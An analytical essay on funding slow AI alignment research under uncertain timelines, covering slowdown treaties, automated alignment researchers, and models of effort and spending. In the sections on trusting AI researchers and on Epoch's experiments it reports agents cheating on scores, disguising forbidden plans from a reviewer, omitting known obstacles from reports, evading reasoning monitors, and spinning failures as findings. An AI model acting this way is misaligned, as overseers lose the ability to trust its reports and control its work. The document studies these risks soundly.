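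The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or roughly 1% of the time a six-year agenda needs. OpenAI paused to fix its containment, not to give slow research time to finish. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses show that a developer can stop when it has a specific fault to repair. A single company would find it much harder to stop for years, particularly if its lead over its rivals is only three to nine months, as in *AI 2027*.

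Kokotajlo's group proposes an agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would last far longer. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author of the plan, told Axios (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Both countries would let inspectors into their data centres, publish their research and raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment.

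Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, partly because of hidden failures and restarted training runs. Safety also requires extra resources, possibly including time. He would rather extend the pause beyond 2040 than go ahead with alignment unsolved.

Alexander explains that a much longer delay has its own risks. Treaties break down, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The group expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a country that secretly used the rest might develop a dangerous system after more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving until a small laboratory can train what now takes a huge data centre.

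If a deal started in January 2029, a funder could begin a six-year agenda that month and have results in January 2035. A twelve-year agenda would finish in January 2041, just after the planned end of the slowdown. But a deal would need equipment for checking what each country's data centres are doing, which Alexander estimates would take one or two years to get ready. A government that began building it at the start of a one-year takeoff would probably finish too late.

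The plan also needs governments to be convinced at the right time. A commenter on the announcement doubted that political leaders would share the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. A funder can act alone on disputed evidence, but a treaty between rival governments requires a sign that everyone recognises and knows the others recognise. Yudkowsky said there would be no such sign.

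Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. In the invented example with a six-year agenda, committing now was worth 20 and waiting was worth 16.2. If a ten-year slowdown in the fast case would let a funder who waited finish in time, a 20% chance of such a slowdown raises the value of waiting to about 18.4. Waiting is better than committing now only if the slowdown is more than about 35% likely.

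Short pauses favour research already under way. If an agenda is three months from completion when the deadline arrives, a six-month pause gives it time to finish. An agenda that the funder starts on the first day of the pause will still need five and a half years when the pause ends.

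## Whether AI researchers can do the slow work later

A funder who starts an agenda too late for people to finish it may still hope that AI systems will. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, but far fewer would be enough to change the calculation. Suppose an agenda would take ten people six years, or 60 person-years. If the work could be divided perfectly, 10,000 AI researchers, each as productive as one person, would finish it in about two days. A person who spent all of next year on the agenda would save them less than an hour.

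William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. They give the manual search for new drugs as an example of work to put off. If AI will soon search much faster, a chemist who screens candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, that people may have no choice but to leave alignment research to AI, because it might need a lot of labour quickly and human researchers are slow and few.

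This threatens the case for early commitment more than nearsightedness does, because it applies even to early work that is perfectly aimed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not extend the advice to alignment, however. They examine a plan to align superintelligence first and then give it the other problems, so alignment cannot be one of the problems it solves. They also advise against deferring work with long delays, such as training people, or any problem that arises before AI can manage it. Misaligned AI could easily arise that early. A funder who defers alignment research is therefore relying on AI systems that can do the research before they are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if misaligned.

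### AI agents as alignment researchers

Such systems partly exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Results are scored on a scale where 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

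*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. It tested ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier research and proposed training methods. In each attempt, an agent had about half an hour on one chip to train a small open model with its method. It then received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

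The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They then took the geometric mean of the shares, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43% instead of 63%.

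The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted ideas for seven of the failures after working for up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

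Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents are cheap enough to make that many attempts, since each cost about $4 an hour in computing fees, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers earned. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which they did not, and the two groups ended with similar scores.

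In an early experiment, they also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to what a funder who waits would be relying on. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

All of this work aimed to improve a score. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. One such failure would be a model concealing its goals until it is very capable. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would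 take days to test.

### Choosing what to work on

Researchers also have to decide which problems and ideas deserve their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can tell a good safety research proposal from a weak one. Ten safety researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time.

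The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. This is barely better than chance, because with only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% most of the time. No other model did better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

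The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Before the discussions, and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, but many disagreed about what would work or what mattered most. A commenter under *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. Some of the models' mistakes may also be easy to fix. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

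Complete projects test judgement better than ten-minute comparisons do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the results and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

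The agents handled the reading, the programming and hundreds of experiments without help. They even proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but they quickly dropped those directions based on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course after that, although they had spent less than half their budget. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

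Epoch AI's staff found similar faults when they gave models tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The two best models in that October round met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees.

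In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within a month, so a funder should not assume that these weaknesses will last for years.

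OpenAI still relies on people for research judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Yet staff credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One staff member thought he was still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure he would stay ahead for long.

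### What AI-written mathematics suggests about theory

Agent foundations research is largely mathematics, and AI has become extremely good at mathematics. In October OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of the resulting papers because of a sign error. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

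AI can therefore solve theoretical problems that people failed to solve for generations, at least once someone has stated them. Wentworth and Lorell's main conjecture about natural latents took about a year longer than expected because their first proof was wrong, and a model like OpenAI's might now settle such a conjecture in days. But nobody could have included the conjecture among the 4,000 problems before Wentworth and Lorell had defined natural latents and seen why it mattered.

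It is tempting to conclude that AI can solve well-posed problems and that people must still choose and frame them. Several of the results do not fit this division:

- To prove a famous conjecture, a mathematician usually has to invent concepts and intermediate problems along the way. An AI that finds such a proof is doing some framing of its own.
- Chen and colleagues' agents chose their own research directions and did as well as the agents that started from human ideas.
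- Agents sometimes fail at well-posed work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

Feedback explains more of the pattern. In mathematics, a definition is useful if it leads to a proof, and a proof checker can confirm the proof at once. Chen's agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea had raised the score. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had no comparable feedback. Their automated reviews identified many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

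AI will probably speed up first the parts of the slow agendas where results are easiest to check, though feedback does not explain everything, since programmers can usually test code. Formal verification has software that checks proofs, which is why AI could write such large ones this year. Interpretability has some good tests. The search for the right concept of agency has almost none, so funders have the least reason to expect AI to take it over soon.

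### Can people recognise good work?

Wentworth objects to deferral on the grounds that outsourcing works badly when clients do not understand what they are buying. People who know nothing about bridges can hire an engineer because other people have driven over the engineer's earlier bridges. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so AI researchers would have no such record. If people cannot tell real solutions from merely plausible ones, additional AI labour will mostly give them more of the latter.

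Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop a similar worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider the possibility that honest AI researchers produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, setting aside cases in which AI systems sabotage the research or everyone knows that it has failed. The developers would then release a misaligned system believing it was safe.

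Small error rates add up when results depend on one another. Suppose 5% of AI-written results are seriously wrong and human reviewers catch four out of five of those. About 1% of the accepted results will be wrong. If a safety argument depends on 20 accepted results, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so asking a second copy to check would help less than asking a different expert.

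A commenter in the discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gave an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers had checked the automation against its specification in many ways, but researchers who studied human behaviour had to point out that pilots could lose track of what the autopilot was doing.

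The usual reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of formal proofs, and often true of experiments that another team can repeat. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI can help with the checking. Automated researchers could start with experiments that people know how to assess, and use them to develop better ways of supervising AI. People could then use those methods to assess research that is harder to judge.

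Another reply is that people are not very good at recognising good safety research now. Researchers who agreed only 53% of the time before discussion would also choose some poor projects if they started early. This weakens Wentworth's objection as an argument for early human work in general, but not the case for early work on how to evaluate research, which would help people supervise AI and choose better projects.

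Carlsmith's plan seems promising for interpretability, where it is often clear what experiment would test a claim about a model. It is less convincing for conceptual work. Theorists at MIRI and elsewhere have spent 13 years on agent foundations and still disagree about which results matter. AI could produce a thousand new theories of agency in a week, but somebody would still have to decide which to build on.

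### Can people trust the AI researchers?

People also need to know whether AI researchers are trying to do the work they were given. Chen and colleagues examined all 1,601 of their agents' attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some disguised a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. But they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

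Newer models may be harder to supervise. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such omissions are more serious in alignment research than in ordinary programming, because the missing obstacle could be the reason a method will fail.

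This objection can make the problem look circular, because people would need aligned AI to align AI. Defenders of deferral reply that the AI researchers do not have to be fully trustworthy. Developers can isolate them, monitor their code and deny them access to the final tests, as Chen and colleagues did. They can also use a weaker model, which would be less dangerous if misaligned, to align a stronger one, as in the experiment with Sonnet 5.

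These precautions work best when people can test whether the research has succeeded. An agent trying to sabotage a method for reducing sycophancy would have to produce a worse score, which people would see, but to sabotage a theory of how goals change as AI becomes more capable, it might only have to emphasise the wrong assumption. Trust matters most for conceptual work like this because people find it hardest to judge.

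### How many months of help?

Even excellent and trustworthy AI researchers could arrive too late. OpenAI says it has met its target of building a "research intern" by September 2026 and plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is about nine months later. If transformative AI followed quickly, AI researchers might have only a year or so to do the slow work.

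Amdahl's law limits how much AI researchers could shorten an agenda. Suppose they become available nine months before the deadline, and a six-year agenda includes six months of steps that nobody can speed up, such as large training runs. They would have to do the remaining 66 months of work in three months, so they would need to be 22 times as fast as people. If the steps that can't be sped up took nine months or more, AI researchers couldn't finish in time at any speed. But if human researchers had already done four years of the other work, only 18 months of it would be left, and AI researchers would need to be six times as fast.

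The example in which 10,000 AI researchers finish a whole agenda in two days is realistic only if almost none of the steps have to follow one another or wait for an experiment. This is a strong reason to start some work early, even if AI will do most of it.

AIs may also be able to help for longer than nine months. Chen and colleagues' agents can already do useful alignment work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that progress on real research tasks is much slower than forecasts such as *AI 2027* imply. If he is right, moderately capable AI researchers could be available for years before the deadline. A slowdown such as Plan A would have the same effect.

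However, AI may accelerate the training of more capable models before it accelerates conceptual work on alignment. Developers can score models easily, and AI may make the fastest progress where feedback is quick. That would leave less time for alignment research, while its slowest part continued at roughly human speed.

### Early work that helps later AI researchers

Some human work is less valuable now because AI may soon be able to do it. A researcher who spends next year tuning training methods against public benchmarks, or writing out long formal proofs by hand, is probably doing work that agents will soon do for a few dollars an hour.

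Other work becomes more valuable because AI researchers will build on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend gathering specialist data and developing well-scoped questions, so that people can use new AI abilities as soon as they appear. They think getting AI help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful when AI labour is growing quickly.

Chen and colleagues' experiment supports them. The agents could work on deception and jailbreaks because people had spent years building tests for both. They needed several tests for each failure, since improving a model on only one test did not carry over to others. The agents also borrowed heavily from earlier research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. For jailbreaks, they adjusted a pattern in the model's activations that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had identified in 2024.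 In one run without the initial literature survey, the agents closed about 21% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29% when they had it.

Gao's strict tests of whether an explanation is complete look like good preparation for using AI labour on interpretability. Every existing method scores zero on them, but an agent could try thousands of new methods. The tests have to measure the right thing, because agents will exploit any flaw much more thoroughly than a human team would.

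People who can judge the results will be scarce as well. They take years to train, and a developer with thousands of AI researchers would need them most in the final months. Baig and colleagues' method could help, since asking researchers to discuss their disagreements and state their confidence made their judgements more consistent.

In agent foundations, the most useful preparation may be to turn vague questions into precise ones. Two researchers who spend 2027 writing twenty good conjectures about abstraction will probably achieve more than two who spend it proving one. The researchers writing conjectures may still have to attempt a few of the proofs, because trying to prove a conjecture is often how a theorist discovers that it addresses the wrong question.

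## How much to commit when the deadline is unknown

A funder can pay two people to write conjectures about abstraction without risking much. Budgeting for a whole agenda is harder, because the three-zone rule requires a known deadline, and a real budget has to work whether the deadline is one year away or thirty.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) compared safety work for an early case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work for a late case, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the late case much more likely, and Ord's 2014 article had favoured groundwork over direct research for the time being. Cotton-Barratt argued that the early case might still deserve more effort than it was getting.

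He starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If nobody knows whether alignment needs 100 person-years or 100,000, then going from 100 to 200 improves the odds about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total resources, *r*, so one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*. Extra work therefore helps most on the problem that will receive the least. The value of extra work on the early case, relative to the late one, is

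*v*(early)/*v*(late) = *p*(early)/*p*(late) × *n*(early)/*n*(late) × *r*(late)/*r*(early).

- *p* is the probability of each case. Researchers at his institute in Oxford gave eight estimates of the ratio, with a median of 0.22.
- *n* measures how well aimed today's work is, compared with work done just before AI arrives. People see the early case more clearly, and the median ratio was 1.5.
- *r* is everything people will have spent on the problem by the time they need the answer. A late arrival leaves decades more for research, in a richer world. The median ratio was 10.

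Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much.

This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. The value of extra work therefore depends on how much work each problem has already had, not on future totals, because one person-year is a larger percentage increase where less has been done. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one. Work on the early case is then worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the late case, which makes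 late-case work about 1.5 times as valuable.

Suppose the late case has received 100 person-years of work so far and will eventually receive 10,000. In the first model, one more person-year now adds 0.01% to the final total, because later researchers dilute it. In the second, it adds 1%, because the amount of later work grows in proportion to the early work. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that the early and late cases deserved similar weight and probably separate efforts, and that work on the late case was useful mainly for the people it drew in.

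Apart from the probabilities, each input to these figures rests on only five guesses by Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, and those for the resource ratio range from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that using a different person's estimates, or a different rate of diminishing returns, might reverse the conclusion.

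### Which inputs have changed

Cotton-Barratt's early case runs from 2015 to 2035, which was long enough for a twelve-year agenda, so his 3.3 was not an argument against slow research in general. A six-year agenda started today would still fit in the remaining time, but a twelve-year one would not.

Ord's current forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and perhaps 45% for the fifty years after that. The ratio of the two is therefore about 0.9, up from 0.22. With the other inputs unchanged, the first model gives about 13 and the second 2.7, so both now favour the early case.

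But the other inputs have changed too. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The following year it offered about $40 million in a single call for proposals. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk already lean strongly towards an early arrival. If the early case has now received three times as much work as the late one, instead of a third as much, the second model's result is 0.3, which again favours the late case.

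For slow agendas, the resource ratio of 10 needs the biggest correction. Cotton-Barratt weights resources by relevance, so labour in 2045 counts in full only if it can replace today's labour, and for serial work it mostly can't. If the late case will receive only as much useful work as the early one, the first model gives 0.9 × 1.5 × 1, or about 1.4, which is close to even. His argument for concentrating on the early case, though strong for work that people could do just as well later, is much weaker for serial work.

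### Ord's case for slower projects

Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. A project that takes five years, and is useless if transformative AI comes first, therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have if it were sure to finish in time.

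His example is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to much influence. He used to think there was no time left to write another one, but now believes he gave that worry too much weight. The same reasoning applies to foundational research, doctorates, new organisations and training students. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI timelines. He thinks the community working on AI risk probably underrates work that needs five years or more, although the rest of the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early.

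Ord's median date is 2038, so a twelve-year agenda keeps about half its value. To be an equally good choice, it would have to be worth twice as much, before that discount, as a project that produces results immediately. A long agenda can realistically meet that requirement, because the best option is often several times better than the next one. Another reason to favour fast work, according to Ord, is that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

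A research agenda can also be finished in time but no longer apply. In early 2017, nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ord is less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world, because more of those details change the longer AI takes. This is a stronger argument against a ten-year plan to catalogue the features of one kind of neural network than against general theory or proof tools.

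### The same sum with Kokotajlo's dates

Ord also gives Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, divided by American presidential terms, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that this happens before January 2029, a 35% chance that it happens in the next four years and a 13% chance that it happens in the four after that. Under this forecast, a project that starts in January 2027 keeps about 72% of its value if it takes two years, 37% if it takes six and 24% if it takes ten.

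Kokotajlo's dates have since moved closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post he co-wrote, forecasts that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. It also puts the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic now makes progress. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up that progress about 1.7 times. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

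Suppose there is a 50% chance that the deadline falls before 2028 and a 25% chance that it falls between 2028 and 2031. A five-year project then keeps 25% of its value, and a one-year project keeps 50%. The five-year project has to be twice as valuable to match the one-year project. It would have to be four times as valuable if the one-year project were certain to finish in time, but a very early deadline hurts nearly all research, including much of the fast kind.

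The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to arrange one. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to finish the five-year project would raise the share the project keeps from 25% to 40%.

Forecasts also change much faster than a slow agenda can. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do almost all remote jobs was 2027. By early 2026 his median for a similar milestone was 2030, and in the November range it is close to the start of 2028. A funder who started a six-year agenda whenever the dates moved later and stopped it whenever they moved earlier would never finish one.

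### Dividing the field's effort

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns also imply a way to divide effort between fast and slow work. If an extra unit of work is worth *p*/*r* in each case, the field gains by moving effort towards the case with the higher value until the two are equal. That happens when

*r*(slow)/*r*(fast) = *p*(late deadline)/*p*(early deadline).

With five years as the dividing line, the formula would put 80% of the field's effort into slow agendas using Ord's dates, and 25% using the dates in the November example. Both figures are upper limits, because fast work often remains useful if AI comes late, while unfinished slow work may be useless if AI comes early. The formula also never gives zero, which is partly an artefact of the logarithm, since the first few person-years on an agenda may achieve nothing.

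Even so, someone who expects AI very soon has reason to want some slow research to continue. The funder in the invented example had one agenda to accept or reject, but a field can support several. A funder should look at what the others already pay for and fill the gaps.

### How fast to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend their capital. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first and at 8.5% in the long run. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. The funder tries to maximize the chance that AI goes well, averaged over all the dates when it might arrive.

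In the model's standard version, the rate of research progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 23% more research. To do ten years of research in one, the funder would have to spend about 2,150 times the annual budget (10^(1/0.3)). This makes late spending very inefficient. But unlike Soares's model, this one sets no minimum time, so enough money could in principle finish the work in a week.

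Cook and Corlouer found that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend between 5% and 35%. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate over the 2020s was about 30% if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The best schedule usually did 5 to 15% better than spending only the growth in capital. In a later version, which let nearly all the inputs vary, the best rate was a steadier 4 to 6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

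The inputs are weak. Cook wrote that he had thought about each of the roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The estimate of available money drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after the article appeared. In the model, a funder with much less money should spend more slowly at first. Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness was that they barely accounted for research that anyone else paid for.

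A commenter thought the approach was sound if one funder controls the whole budget. With several funders who respond to one another, the problem becomes a game and can have a different answer. The commenter also found that the value of last-minute spending depended on the units the model used for money, and considered the numbers unreliable. Cook replied that the main results assume no last-minute spending. Others doubted that there were enough good projects to absorb so much money.

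A rival model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives a best spending rate of no more than 5% a year even if AGI comes early, though its author says the model is not correct. Overall, this work gives moderate support for spending faster than funders did in 2022, but very little for any exact rate. It also suggests that funders can spend now and still have money to spend later. If the capital grows by 8.5% a year, a funder can spend 8% a year on research and still have all the original money when better evidence arrives.

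### A small team that lasts

Suppose the hypothetical six-year agenda needs 60 person-years of work. Of these, 18 are for steps that must be done in order, which three people can complete in six years. The other 42 can be split among any number of people once those steps are finished. Funding everything from the start commits all 60 person-years before anyone knows whether the threat is real. Funding only the team of three at first commits 18, or 30% of the total. If evidence confirms the threat in year 6, another 42 people can still finish the agenda by year 7, the deadline in the fast case.

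The example overstates the case for small teams. It assumes that 42 trained people are free to start at once, and that the three can complete the chain without the experiments the others would have run. Three people may also share blind spots, and they are easy to lose. MIRI's agent foundations work had run for 11 years when the team left in a single month.

### Staged grants

Funders outside the AI companies mostly pay for research in short stages. The main examples are Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research and the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with money from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the recommended project lengths. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since used a similar range of lengths in a call for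 projects to improve high-stakes decisions.

| Call | Length of a project | Size of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 6 months to 2 years | $50,000 to $5 million |
| UK AISI, 2025 | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Coefficient Giving, to February 2026 | 6 months to 2 years | Typically $100,000 to $1 million |

Short grants do not rule out long research. Open Philanthropy also offered general support to existing research organisations and start-up money for new academic laboratories, with no stated time limit for either. But it set a higher bar for new institutes, conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The same document argues that aligning superintelligence seems to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. The higher bar may be reasonable if most such proposals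 are weak, but it makes the longest research agendas harder to start.

The Alignment Project funds a good deal of basic science. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the safety community underrates. With £27 million for 60 projects, the average grant is at most £450,000, enough for perhaps two researchers for two years.

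Funding research in stages lets a funder stop cheaply, as ARIA did before it paid out £18 million. But it gives researchers less security and favours work that produces something to show at each stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. That suits a series of experiments, but a theorist who spends two years finding out that a definition is wrong has also made progress, and would have trouble promising it in advance.

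The risk of losing funding also compounds with each renewal. A twelve-year agenda on two-year grants needs five renewals. If each has an 80% chance, the agenda has about a 33% chance of receiving all its funding. Some refusals would be deserved, but others would come from a change of staff or budget. In February 2026, UK AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. *The Alignment Project* later reported that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

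A funder could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing a few salaries for six years and releasing the money for experiments in stages. If the agenda turned out to be useless, the funder would lose the salary money, but that is usually the smaller part.

### General skills and tools

People and tools can serve whichever threat model turns out to be right. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that direct work to prepare for early AI also builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Anthropic drew on such a community when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spending on people and tools also comes closest to Cotton-Barratt's second model, in which work attracts more work. Ord recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance when they first met ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it.

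General preparation cannot replace every slow research agenda. For example, having a hundred engineers who can train probes does not give the field a theory of agency. Tools also lose value once AI can build better ones. Forethought adds that people cannot put off all the work that matters for later AI without losing something.

### Conditions agreed in advance

A funder can also decide in advance what would make it expand or close an agenda. Wentworth's rule, to change strategy when AGI is 18 to 24 months away, is one such condition. It already applies if Kokotajlo's November dates are right. A funder might also promise to triple a team if two independent groups find hidden goals in leading models, and to close the agenda if someone shows that its central method cannot work.

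Such conditions save time when the evidence arrives and protect people from looking foolish. Cotton-Barratt noted that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on a case with a 1% chance, since the work will very probably look like a waste afterwards. Researchers and funders who wrote down their reasons and stopping point can at least show that the bet was sensible when they made it.

But people have to choose the conditions before they understand the problem well, and a badly chosen one can do damage. Suppose a funder had agreed to close all its slow agendas once Kokotajlo's median for automated AI research was less than 18 months away. It would have closed them last month. If the forecast moved back again next year, the funder could restore the budget within weeks but might need years to rebuild the teams. A milder response to a short forecast is to stop hiring, keep paying the core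 team, and ask the researchers to write up whatever engineers could already use. The funder can wait to close an agenda until it has evidence about the agenda itself, such as a proof that its approach fails or an AI system that has already done the work.
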